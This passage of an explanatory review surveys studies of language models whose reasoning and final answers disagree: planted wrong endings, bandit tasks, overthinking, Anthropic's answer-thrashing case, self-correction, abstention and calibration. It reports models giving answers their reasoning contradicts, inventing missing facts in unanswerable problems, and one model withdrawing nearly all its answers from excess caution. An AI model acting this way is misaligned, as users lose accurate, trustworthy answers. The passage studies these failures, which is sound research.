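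Chance could explain part of the effect. The published random seeds suggest that the program sampled its replies, and a sampled reply sometimes contains an unlikely answer letter. If this happened with a probability of 1 percent per round, about 8 percent of questions ($1-0.99^8$) would get a wrong answer at some point in eight rounds, which is more than the 6 percent in the table. Sampling the reply many times from the end of the same trace would show how much of the effect is due to chance. Chance probably does not explain all of it, because the researchers report that the failures were concentrated where the user had named a wrong option.

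Having the model write a new answer to match its trace whenever the two disagreed made things worse. On MT-Consistency, this corrected 13 percent of the replies it changed and spoiled 56 percent, and final accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, it corrected 19 percent and spoiled 35 percent.

Li, Krishnan and Padman explain that a trace written under pressure also contains the option that the user suggested, so the new answer may be that option instead. A simpler reason is that the repair runs only when the trace and the answer disagree, so when it spoils a right answer, the trace must have had the wrong conclusion. If so many repairs did harm, the final answer was probably right more often than the trace was when the two disagreed. Without the answer key, an outside reader can't tell right reasoning followed by a wrong answer from wrong reasoning followed by a right one.

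### A right solution with a wrong last line

In the pushback study, the researchers could not control when the mismatch occurred. Garcia (2026) created it deliberately in *The Last Word Often Wins*. Garcia took worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and changed only the final statement, so that steps leading to 24 might end with "The answer is 26." A model then read the problem and the altered solution and gave its own answer.

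Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, gave the planted answer to 63 percent of 500 problems, though it could often use the solution's steps. On a subset of 200, it got 58 percent right when given the solution without its final statement, compared with 6 percent when it had only the problem and had to answer immediately.

Garcia also tested solutions with wrong steps and a right last line. These are the shares of 300 problems that Qwen 2.5-3B got right:

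| | Right last line | Wrong last line |
|---|---|---|
| Right steps | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong steps | 95% | 2% |

Correct steps only partly made up for a wrong last line, while a correct last line almost completely made up for wrong steps. The newer Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

The position of the wrong answer also matters. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 59 percent of the time when it was the last step of the solution, but only 2 percent of the time when the same answer appeared in a heading above the problem. Some researchers insert errors into traces to test their *faithfulness*, meaning whether they describe the process that produced the answer. These tests could mislead, because an error near the end may have a large effect only because that is where the answer is stated.

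Larger models usually did not follow the planted answer. On one version of the test, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 59 percent of the time, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 30 percent of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B once in 100 problems. With a more forceful wrong ending, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in all 200 problems, so a comparison of models needs the same wording for each. Nothing in these results suggests that the far larger models of late 2026 would follow a planted answer.

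It is also debatable whether following the last line is a mistake. A model given a finished solution and asked for the answer may reasonably report the one the solution gives. Garcia partly addressed this by having Qwen 2.5-3B write its own solutions and then planting wrong endings in them. The model followed the planted endings 69 percent of the time. This shows that a wrong last line can change a small model's answer, but because Garcia wrote the endings, it doesn't show how a model comes to write one. It also doesn't explain the tonsil case, where the trace ended with the right letter and copying it would have produced the right answer.

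### Working out a rule and not following it

A model can also work out what to do and then do something else. The best-known experiment on this *knowing-doing gap* uses a bandit problem, in which a player has several buttons, each with an unknown average reward, and tries to get the highest total reward over a fixed number of presses. Pressing the best button so far is safe, but an untried one may be better.

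One standard rule, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", gives each button a score and always presses the one with the highest. For a button that the player has pressed $n_i$ times in $t$ presses, with an average reward of $\bar r_i$, the score is

$$\text{UCB}_i=\bar r_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}.$$

The square root is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. For an untried button, $n_i$ is zero and the score is infinite, so the rule tries every button once before it repeats any.

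In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) told Google's Gemma 2 27B, a 2024 model, to write down the UCB rule, calculate each button's score and press a button accordingly. It played 64 games of 50 presses each. They counted its reasoning as correct if its calculations gave the highest score to the button the rule actually favoured, even if the numbers were slightly off.

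The model reasoned correctly in 87 percent of the steps, but in most of those it then pressed the best button among those it had already tried, which Schmied and colleagues call the *greedy* choice. After correct reasoning, the model made the greedy choice in 58 percent of the steps and followed the rule in 21 percent. If these are shares of all steps, as the published totals suggest, the model acted on its correct calculation about 24 percent of the time ($21/87$).

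The researchers counted a press as greedy only if it differed from the press the rule required. Once a player has tried every button, the greedy press and the required press are always the same. So every press counted as greedy came while at least one button was untried, and the "correct reasoning" before it could be as simple as noting that an untried button has an infinite score. The experiment shows a model repeatedly pressing familiar buttons instead of untried ones, which is a much narrower failure than not acting on its knowledge.

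In their example, Gemma had pressed the blue button four times and the green one seven times. It gave them scores of 1.17 and 1.47 (both should be about 1.6) and correctly gave the other buttons an infinite score, commenting, "We'll explore these later". It then wrote, "The button with the highest UCB value is green," and pressed green. Its action matched its conclusion, but the conclusion contradicted the scores. Both were part of the reasoning, which was counted as correct because the grading was based only on the scores.

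Ignoring the rule may not have hurt the model's results much. With 20 buttons and only 50 presses, Gemma 2 27B did better than UCB in the researchers' main comparison, which did not ask it to follow the rule. They attribute this to the short games, in which UCB uses 20 presses just to try every button. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), which tests models on long-running decision tasks, makes the related criticism that measuring the harm from the knowing-doing gap requires knowing how much a correct inference would have helped. Comparing a model with a player who has hidden information can't show this, because it doesn't separate the model's failures to know something from its failures to act on what it knew.

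Schmied and colleagues also trained the smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by rewarding them for doing well in such games. Both models came closer to the best possible total reward, and the 2B model tried more of the buttons. An extra reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share it tried from 50 to 70 percent. The researchers say that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but these results concern total reward and exploration. They did not report repeating the UCB test on a trained model, and they did not train the 27B model that had taken it.

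*PaperGuide* (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-7B a similar test with three buttons before and after training, although the training was for reading scientific papers. The model acted on correct reasoning 41.6 percent of the time before training and 50.3 percent afterwards. A random press would be right 33 percent of the time, so neither result is impressive. The model's reasoning was also correct in fewer than one step in six, both before and after, so the test measures calculation more than whether the model acts on correct reasoning. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) similarly found that, early in training on bandit problems, its models wrote the correct UCB formula but got the arithmetic wrong.

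Calculation errors are the easier problem to fix, because a model can write the rule as a program and have a computer run it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this also avoids the knowing-doing gap if the program makes the choice too. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that for GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap between beliefs and actions largely closed in games with two possible actions but reappeared in games with three.

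### Reaching the right answer and carrying on

A trace can also reach the right answer and then end with a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call this *harmful overthinking* in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They cut each trace after every line, added a sentence in which the model announces that it suddenly has the answer, and recorded the answer it then gave. They counted a trace as harmful overthinking if any of these early answers was right and the final one was wrong. The final answer may still agree with the trace, because the trace itself changed its conclusion along the way.

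The researchers mainly tested models that answer questions about pictures. One question was about what would happen to a pictured food web if the gulls disappeared. The model first answered correctly that the krill would decrease. It then gave the herring as its final answer, although it had written in its explanation that the herring would increase. This is a strict gap because the explanation already contained the sentence that decides the question.

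They also tested two text-only models:

| Model and test | Right with no trace | Right with full trace | Right at some point | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

On GPQA, half of Qwen3's wrong answers came after a point where it would have answered correctly. On AIME, the share was 80 percent, though AIME has only 30 problems a year. The table also shows that both models did far better with a full trace than with none.

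The column "right at some point" gives the model many chances to be counted as right. Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged about 125 lines, so a model wavering between four options would probably land on the right one at some stage. A right answer at line 30 may therefore have been a guess, in which case the model lost no knowledge by later abandoning it. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions, whereas they found harmful overthinking more often on questions without options (24 percent compared with 11). That is a fair point, since a three-digit AIME answer is hard to guess. But the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty, and a trace might mention the right number among several candidates before the model has any good reason to prefer it.

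In the picture tests, the researchers checked whether models were simply thinking for too long by stopping a model once its early answer had stayed the same for a set number of lines. The strictest setting shortened traces from 17 lines to 5, but accuracy fell from 66.5 to 63.2 percent and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1 to 14.1 percent. Stopping at exactly the right line would have helped a lot, but finding that line requires the answer key, as does knowing when to trust a trace over the answer that follows it.

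A separate model sorted 4,842 of these failures by cause. Usually the tested model had changed its reading of the picture or drawn a conclusion that its reasoning didn't support. Arithmetic slips were not the most common cause for any model on any test.

### "I keep writing 48"

Experiments like these measure how often models make such errors, and changing one detail at a time can show what affects that rate. They seldom show why a particular reply went wrong. The company that trained the model can sometimes find out, because it can search the training data and examine the network while it generates a reply.

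Anthropic did this for a strange failure that it describes in the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a new model.) During training, the model was working out the area of a triangle. It reached the equation

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}S=-12,$$

which gives $S=24$. It wrote 48, corrected this to 24, and then gave 48 as its final answer anyway. "I keep writing 48 by accident," it wrote, and continued to switch between the two numbers. It wrote that the answer was 24 in capital letters, suggested that a demon had possessed it, and announced that it was going to type 48 because its fingers were clearly possessed. At the end it derived 24 once more, correctly, and put 48 in the box for the final answer.

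Anthropic calls this behaviour *answer thrashing* and had also seen it in the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. The model was trained by attempting problems and getting a reward when its answer matched a stored one. The stored answer to this problem was wrongly given as 48, so training had rewarded the model for answering 48, even though it got 24 each time it worked through the problem properly. Anthropic often found wrong stored answers like this one behind answer thrashing.

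Two measurements support this account. An attribution graph traced the final 48 back to an internal feature Anthropic labelled "say 48", which was already active while the model was reading the problem. A second tool, which translates internal activity into sentences, described the activity at one point in the problem statement as recognition of a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. The model seems to have memorised 48 as the answer before it had calculated anything.

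This resembles the altered puzzles, where a puzzle's similarity to a famous problem leads models to give the familiar solution. Here, though, the model also solved the problem correctly and said repeatedly that the other number was a mistake, before giving that number as its answer. Those statements are the separate signal that was missing from Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw test.

The memorised answer explains why the model wrote 48 once, but not why so many corrections failed. Each failed correction added another statement that the answer is 48 to the text the model was continuing, and in Garcia's experiments a stated answer near the end strongly influenced small models. These repeated statements may have contributed to the later failures, although nobody has tested this on Opus 4.6. The published transcript contains only selected striking lines, so it doesn't show how long the model went on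 or how it reasoned between them.

Anthropic reports "a number of cases" of this thrashing in training but gives no rate. It saw no distressed behaviour of this kind in ordinary trial use and does not expect much of it outside training. That makes sense if wrong labels are the main cause, since few users will ask one of the mislabelled problems. The card reports that a feature associated with panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5 percent of training episodes, but this is not a rate of thrashing, because the feature was also active in many long traces that showed no distress. Features associated with frustration and with admitting a slip were active in some of the thrashing episodes too.

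The system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, still has a section on the behaviour. According to *Answer Thrashing*, a web page that summarises that section, the model would try to write one word, write another, recognise the mistake and make it again. It usually recovered and finished the task, which is a better outcome than the boxed 48, but occasionally it submitted an empty answer. No count of how often this happens in the newest models has turned up.

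One well-documented case is enough to prove that a model can work out the right answer, reject the wrong one and still give the wrong one. It also suggests a cause, which others can test by training a model on some deliberately mislabelled problems and looking for the same behaviour. But one case can't show how often this cause explains ordinary mismatches between reasoning and answers. Qwen3's output on the tonsils question looks similar, but nobody has looked for a "say D" feature in that model.

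## Whether models that detect an error correct it

To correct a mistake, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the mistake, decide to revise, and then revise correctly. In the triangle problem, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to revise but wrote the wrong number again. Other models fail at an earlier step, either because they never detect the mistake or because they point it out and continue without revising it.

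### Why good detection can gain almost nothing

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It then checks its work and flags 30 answers, of which 20 are wrong and 10 are right. It detects errors well, flagging two thirds of its wrong answers and only one in seven of its right ones. But when it revises the flagged answers, it corrects only 5 of the 20 wrong ones and makes 4 of the 10 right ones wrong, so its score rises only from 70 to 71.

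In general, if $a$ is the accuracy before checking, the change is

$$(1-a)\,d\,r-a\,f\,s,$$

where $d$ is the share of wrong answers that the model flags, $r$ is the share of those that it repairs, $f$ is the share of right answers that it flags, and $s$ is the share of those that it spoils. In the example this is $0.3\times\tfrac23\times\tfrac14-0.7\times\tfrac17\times\tfrac25=0.01$. With the same four rates, a model that started with 90 right answers would end up with between 86 and 87. A more accurate model has fewer mistakes to repair and more right answers to spoil, so it needs better judgment to gain anything from checking.

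Detecting errors can still be useful when a model is poor at correcting them. If the model withdrew the 30 answers it flagged instead of revising them, 60 of the remaining 70 would be right, or 86 percent.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

An early paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), found that models could not improve their reasoning by checking it without outside information. Feedback from running a program or using a calculator did help. The paper also recommended that researchers report how much computation self-correction uses, since that computation could instead go to other methods, such as voting among several answers.

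A month later, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) tested separately whether models can find mistakes in a chain of reasoning and whether they can fix them. Models were poor at finding even clear-cut mistakes. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was and let it continue from there, its results improved on all five types of problem, which suggests that the main obstacle was finding the mistake.

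Newer reasoning models are much better at that. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the test, in which a model has to identify the first wrong step. These are some of their results, in percent:

| Type of problem | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking | GPT-OSS-120B | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 17.1 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 73.5 | 88.7 |
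| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 78.3 | 82.7 |
| Arithmetic | 44.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 62.3 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 2.8 | 50.8 | 50.7 | 64.3 |

The two Qwen3 models are the same size, and the one trained to reason did much better on three types of problem and about the same on the other two. But two large reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces did worse than GPT-4 on logical deduction and sorting words. The problems have been public since 2023, so some of them may have been in newer models' training data.

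### The same mistake in a model's own words

A model may be able to recognise a mistake and still leave it in its own reply. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model continues a reply that already begins with "The answer is 3". Models usually corrected the error when the user made it, but often stopped after the wrong answer when it was in their own reply.

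Tsui calls the difference the *self-correction blind spot* and measures it as

$$1-\frac{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{error in own reply})}{P(\text{right final answer}\mid\text{error in user's message})}.$$

It averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models without reasoning traces. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 percent. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in own reply | Error in own reply, then "Wait" |
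|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

The effect of "Wait" shows that these models could often have corrected the error but didn't. But every question in the test came with an error, so the scores don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. In the invented example, right answers that became wrong cancelled out most of the gain.

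It is also unclear how much the blind spot depends on who made the mistake. A model has to respond when a user states a wrong answer, and a correction is the obvious response, but once its own reply contains an answer, the natural next step is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the author of the error from its position in the conversation. One result suggests that position matters: Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 66 percent of the grade-school errors in its own reply but only 43 percent of the trivial ones, which are easier to spot but leave nothing more to write. But the open models showed the opposite pattern.

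An inserted error is also one that the model might never have made. Tsui therefore collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own mistakes as if a user had written them. The models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of mistakes that the models could have caught, but the true share may be lower, because a model that retries a question will sometimes get it right without recognising the mistake. For small models' own mistakes, failing to detect them therefore seems to be a bigger problem than failing to act on them.

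### Recovering in the middle of a trace

Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot in Tsui's test. Qwen3-32B reached the right answer after an error in its own reply 4.5 percent of the time with thinking off and 89.4 percent of the time with thinking on. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Words such as "wait" and "however" are rare in the examples developers use to train ordinary chatbots, while a typical example for training reasoning models contains dozens of them.

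von Recum and colleagues tested recovery in more detail. They took correct traces by nine open reasoning models, cut each one off at five different points, and disturbed it in one of seven ways, such as adding a wrong step or replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued the trace eight times.

One problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 written in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original. The answer is 64, since $564=9\times64-12$. The researchers inserted the "fact" that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. This is plainly false. For the number 10, nine times the number is 90, but 10 less than 510 is 500.

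In most settings, the models reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly every problem. Larger models recovered more often, and early disturbances did more harm than late ones. However, the researchers used only problems that all nine models could solve, so the results show only that models can recover on problems they are already able to solve.

Recovering from some disturbances also more than tripled the length of the trace. Rewording the trace in a plainer style, while keeping its meaning, made it shorter but lowered accuracy. The rewording had removed expressions of doubt such as "let me check", and the researchers conclude that these expressions help models recover. This fits the effect of "Wait" in Tsui's experiment, although rewording a long calculation may also lose details that the model needs.

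### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, the keep-or-withdraw test published in April 2026, contains six tasks:

| Task | Questions | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 98 | Applies patterns learned from made-up words |
| Metacognition | 90 | Judges claims and rates its confidence |
| Social cognition | 116 | Interprets word meanings, false beliefs and irony |
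| Attention | 60 | Picks out the relevant information among distractions |
| Executive functions | 88 | Compares quantities and switches between rules |
| Prospective regulation | 72 | Chooses whether to answer, take a hint or decline |

On the first five tasks, the model also chooses whether to bet that its answer is right. The main score is again the difference between its withdrawal rates for wrong and right answers. In the invented example, the score would be 52 percentage points if the model withdrew every answer it flagged. Cacioli found three main patterns among the 20 models:

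| Pattern | Models | Cacioli's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Kept nearly every answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro; Qwen 80B Think | Monitoring without control |
| Withdrew nearly every answer | DeepSeek-R1 | An anomaly, caused by excessive caution |
| Withdrew wrong answers more often | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (39 points) and Haiku 4.5 (32); Qwen Coder 480B (31), 80B Instruct (30) and 235B (23); GPT-5.4 (28) and GPT-5.4 mini (23); Gemma 3 12B (21) | Monitoring and control together |

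The other six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, fitted none of these patterns overall. GLM-5 scored 14.6 points, just below the cutoff of 15. Moving the cutoffs by five points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models.

The first pattern may not be "monitoring without control", because a model with no monitoring would also keep all its answers. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 91 to 99 percent of its answers on each of the first five tasks, which looks like the reverse, control without monitoring. However, four of those tasks can't show whether it distinguishes wrong answers from right ones, because it answered every question on them correctly. Cacioli suggests that its long reasoning raises enough doubt to make it withdraw on principle. It may also have misunderstood the question about withdrawing answers.

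The scores of accurate models depend on very few mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.0 points on executive functions, its best result by far. It got 86 of the 88 questions right (97.7 percent) and two wrong. Its score matches what it would get by withdrawing both wrong answers and six right ones. If the overall score is a plain average of the five tasks, leaving out executive functions lowers it from 39 to 26 points. Cacioli also asked each question only once.

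Accuracy and this score have a correlation of 0.16 across the models, which points to almost no relationship. Cacioli describes the two rankings as largely inverted, meaning that the most accurate models are the worst at withdrawing their mistakes. Some models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, do fit that description.

In the sixth task, a model chooses whether to answer directly, take a hint first, or decline. A right answer earns full credit without a hint and half credit with one, and declining earns a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6 percent of the time, although both were fairly good at withdrawing wrong answers on the other tasks. Cacioli concludes that they monitor their answers afterwards but don't regulate their approach beforehand. Yet a hint can raise the expected score only when the chance of answering correctly without one is below 50 percent. Sonnet earned 91 percent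 of the available credit, so answering directly was usually the best choice. Haiku 4.5, which Cacioli credits with both monitoring and regulating, took more hints and earned 80 percent.

On one group of six learning questions, 17 of the 20 models got every question wrong, kept all their answers and bet that each was right. Being willing to revise would not have helped these models, because they gave no sign of having detected a problem.

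### Answering a question that has no answer

Sometimes the mistake is in the question. For Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, about 100 students contributed science questions with natural-looking flaws, such as a false premise or a missing quantity. The researchers tested models on 1,000 of these that two annotators had both judged impossible to answer as written. The table shows the percentage of questions in which each model recognised the flaw:

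| Model | Simply asked to answer | Also told to mention any problem | Asked whether there is a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |

Ahn and colleagues call the difference between the first and last columns a *know-act gap*. Some of it is probably real. But every question was flawed, as with Wu and colleagues' impossible requests, so the last column doesn't show whether the models can tell flawed questions from sound ones. Asking a model whether a question has a problem also prompts it to look for one.

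Some of the flaws also matter more than others. In one example, someone has tested a classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative cases and reports 95 percent accuracy, 90 percent precision and 85 percent recall. The question asks for the F1 score. These figures can't all be right, because that precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 88 percent. But the F1 score depends only on precision and recall:

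$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.90\times0.85}{0.90+0.85}\approx0.874.$$

GPT-4 gave this answer without mentioning the conflict. A careful person would point it out, but many would still give 0.874.

Other replies are harder to defend. In another question, a pile of cards contains 543 clubs, and Jake takes 561 of them and returns 111. GPT-4 calculated $543-561+111=93$. When the researchers asked whether the question had a problem, GPT-4 answered that Jake had taken more clubs than the pile contained. The researchers compared 646 pairs of replies like these. In about 35 percent, GPT-4 had done the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible, and in about 25 percent it had answered only the part of the question that made sense.

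In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five small reasoning models competition problems that they had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a crucial fact. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The weakest model abstained on only 17 percent of the unanswerable problems in the main test set, and the best, Qwen3-14B, on 54 percent.

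The models failed in two ways. Some made up the missing information. In a question about the price of an appliance, one model added a $9.99 handling charge that wasn't in the question. The exact figure may come from the original competition problem, in which case this is the same kind of recall that causes errors on altered puzzles. Other models repeated the same steps until they reached their length limit. On a problem with an undefined mathematical operation, one repeatedly wrote that information might be missing and then looked for another way to solve it.

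Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had recognised the flaw by interrupting the traces and asking for an answer. In more than half of the circular traces, the model correctly abstained at least once. However, a wavering model that is interrupted many times has many chances to say "I don't know". The researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and often got a correct explanation, but that request already reveals that there is a flaw.

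When interrupted, the models said "I don't know" less often and less confidently in traces that ended badly than in traces that ended in a proper abstention. So in many cases the detection was probably weak. "Err knowingly" describes a model that keeps stating that the problem lacks information better than it describes one that would have abstained at only a few points.

### Prompts and second models that check the reasoning

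If a model detects mistakes but doesn't act on them, a prompt that forces it through each step might help. Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026), in *Think²*, divided the work into planning, monitoring and evaluation. Volunteers then compared Qwen3-8B's replies to this prompt with its replies to three simpler ones, across 580 pairs. For the replies in which they found a mistake, they recorded how far the model got in correcting it:

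| | Structured prompt | Ordinary step-by-step prompt | All three simpler prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a mistake | 24 | 12 | 43 |
| Model said something might be wrong | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Identified the mistake | 14 | 4 | 12 |
| Tried to fix it | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Improved the answer | 12 | 3 | 7 |

This is the most direct measurement of the four steps considered here. With the simpler prompts, the model tried 20 fixes but identified only 12 mistakes, so at least eight fixes were guesses. With the structured prompt, almost every identified mistake led to a better answer. The reported rate of successful correction rose about threefold, from 16 to 50 percent. When the structured prompt is compared with only the ordinary step-by-step prompt, the rates are 12 out of 24 and 3 out of 12, a difference that could be due to chance.

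The volunteers also seem to have missed many mistakes. They found mistakes in 4 percent of the replies to the structured prompt. Their examples came from two sets of questions, and in the automatic tests the same model with the same prompt gave wrong final answers to 8 percent of one set and 17 percent of the other. Perhaps the volunteers mostly noticed the mistakes that the model had pointed out, which would make its corrections look more successful than they were.

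On grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy was 91.7 percent with both the standard and the structured prompt. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B, which had no training in long reasoning, fell from 80.7 percent with the standard prompt to 69.6 percent with the structured one. On a set of questions about finding and correcting errors, the structured prompt raised Llama's accuracy from 52.9 to 68.1 percent, but an ordinary step-by-step prompt raised it to 75.0 percent.

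A second model can also do the monitoring. In Dong, Ye and colleagues' *Meta-R1* (2025), a small model monitors a larger one's reasoning. The small model checks the latest passage at regular intervals and when words such as "wait" become frequent, and it can insert advice into the trace. With the better of two small monitors, average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose from 84.0 to 87.0 percent for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and from 87.4 to 89.5 percent for a 32-billion-parameter one. The traces also became shorter.

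Dong and colleagues report a gain of up to 27.3 percent, which matches the relative difference between 55.0 and 70.0 percent on one set of problems. The weakest competing method scored 55.0 percent on that set, while the unmodified model scored 64.4 percent. The set has only 30 problems, so the gain over the unmodified model was fewer than two problems, yet it accounts for more than half of the three-point average improvement. The system also plans the work in advance and limits its length. Removing only the monitoring lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on one set and 0.7 on another.

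### Training models to check first

Training can make a model check its work routinely. After Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. On grade-school mathematics, the model went from correcting 2 percent of the errors in its own replies to correcting 36 percent. But the share of a user's errors it corrected fell from 65 to 56 percent, and this decline accounts for part of the reduction in the blind spot.

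Ahn and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B's own diagnoses and answers to train it to begin each reply by choosing whether to diagnose or answer the question. Without any hint in the prompt, the share of flawed questions it handled properly rose from 10.8 to 67.8 percent, while its score on a difficult science exam hardly changed. The model already had most of the ability it needed, and training made it use that ability by default.

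The cost is that a model may start diagnosing questions that have nothing wrong with them. In another version, which learned from GPT's replies, about one in eight sound questions about cause and effect got a diagnosis instead of an answer. The trained model also still tended to pick the closest option when none was right. Asked how many electrons an atom has if its first two levels are full, with the options 2, 4 and 6, it chose 6. (Ahn and colleagues give the correct answer as 8, but it is 10.)

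### When another system takes over

*SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which a second model can overrule a reasoning model. Every few hundred tokens, a fast model called Jev estimates the probability that the reasoning model has detected a flaw in the question but is still trying to answer it. If the probability is high, the system inserts a reminder to check whether the problem gives enough information. If the behaviour continues, the system ends the reasoning and writes that the problem can't be answered, leaving the reasoning model only to explain why.

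Qwen3-8B's abstention rate on unanswerable problems rose from 70.5 to 87.2 percent, and the rate for a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces rose from 38.2 to 59.4 percent. On a subset of the problems, reminders alone had almost no effect, changing the rate from 72 to 74 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 36 to 32 percent for the other model. Using the takeover without reminders worked about as well as using both.

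One problem had a fraction whose denominator was missing its last term. Qwen3-8B identified the omission at once, but then used 6,148 tokens to produce an answer that assumed a value for the term. With SOMA, an outside system, it abstained after 1,392 tokens. The model's text contained the information needed to decide to abstain, but SOMA had to make that decision.

The takeovers also stopped Qwen3-8B from answering some sound problems, and its accuracy on those fell from 88.7 to 84.9 percent. Whether the system is worth using therefore depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If they make up a share $u$ of all questions, and every question counts equally, the system improves the total score when

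$$16.7\,u>3.8\,(1-u),$$

which requires $u$ to be above about 19 percent. The test sets were half unanswerable, but most people's questions probably aren't. A method by Liu and colleagues, which reads the model's internal activity and then encourages it to abstain, achieved nearly the same abstention rate in this comparison with a smaller loss of accuracy, so it would pay off above about 12 percent.

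Both reasoning models in these tests have only 8 billion parameters. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, larger models from the same family abstained more often without help, so the largest models of late 2026 may gain less from such a system. They would also get more answers right without it, so it could make them lose more correct answers.

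## What models report about their confidence and their own reasoning

SOMA estimates from the outside whether a reasoning model has detected a problem. A simpler approach is to ask the model how sure it is of its answer, or how it got there. Models reply fluently to both questions even when their replies are false, so researchers need a way to check them.

### Confidence on ten answers

A model's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right. When a calibrated model gives answers with 80 percent confidence, 80 percent of them are right. Calibration doesn't require the model to identify which answers are wrong.

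Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives a confidence of 60 percent for every answer. Model B gives 80 percent for five answers, four of which are right, and 40 percent for the other five, two of which are right. Model C gives 99 percent for its six right answers and 95 percent for its four wrong ones.

A common measure, *expected calibration error*, groups the answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share that are right:

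$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers are in group $b$. AUROC, which Althoubi applied to agreement between samples, can also show how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If $c$ is the confidence in a randomly chosen answer of each kind, it is

$$P(c_{\text{right}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12\,P(c_{\text{right}}=c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

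Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. For Model B, the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half gives $(12+5)/24\approx0.71$.

| | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.71 |
| Model C | 0.39 | 1.00 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but its confidence doesn't help identify the four mistakes. Model C is badly calibrated, but someone who knew how its confidence relates to its accuracy could keep only correct answers by discarding every answer with less than 99 percent confidence.

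A model can also get better at a task and worse at telling which of its answers are wrong. Suppose Model B learns to solve the three questions it got wrong at 40 percent confidence, and now reports 90 percent confidence in all ten answers. Nine are right, so it is still perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC has dropped from 0.71 to 0.5, because its one wrong answer has the same confidence as the right ones.

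### What the confidence studies have found

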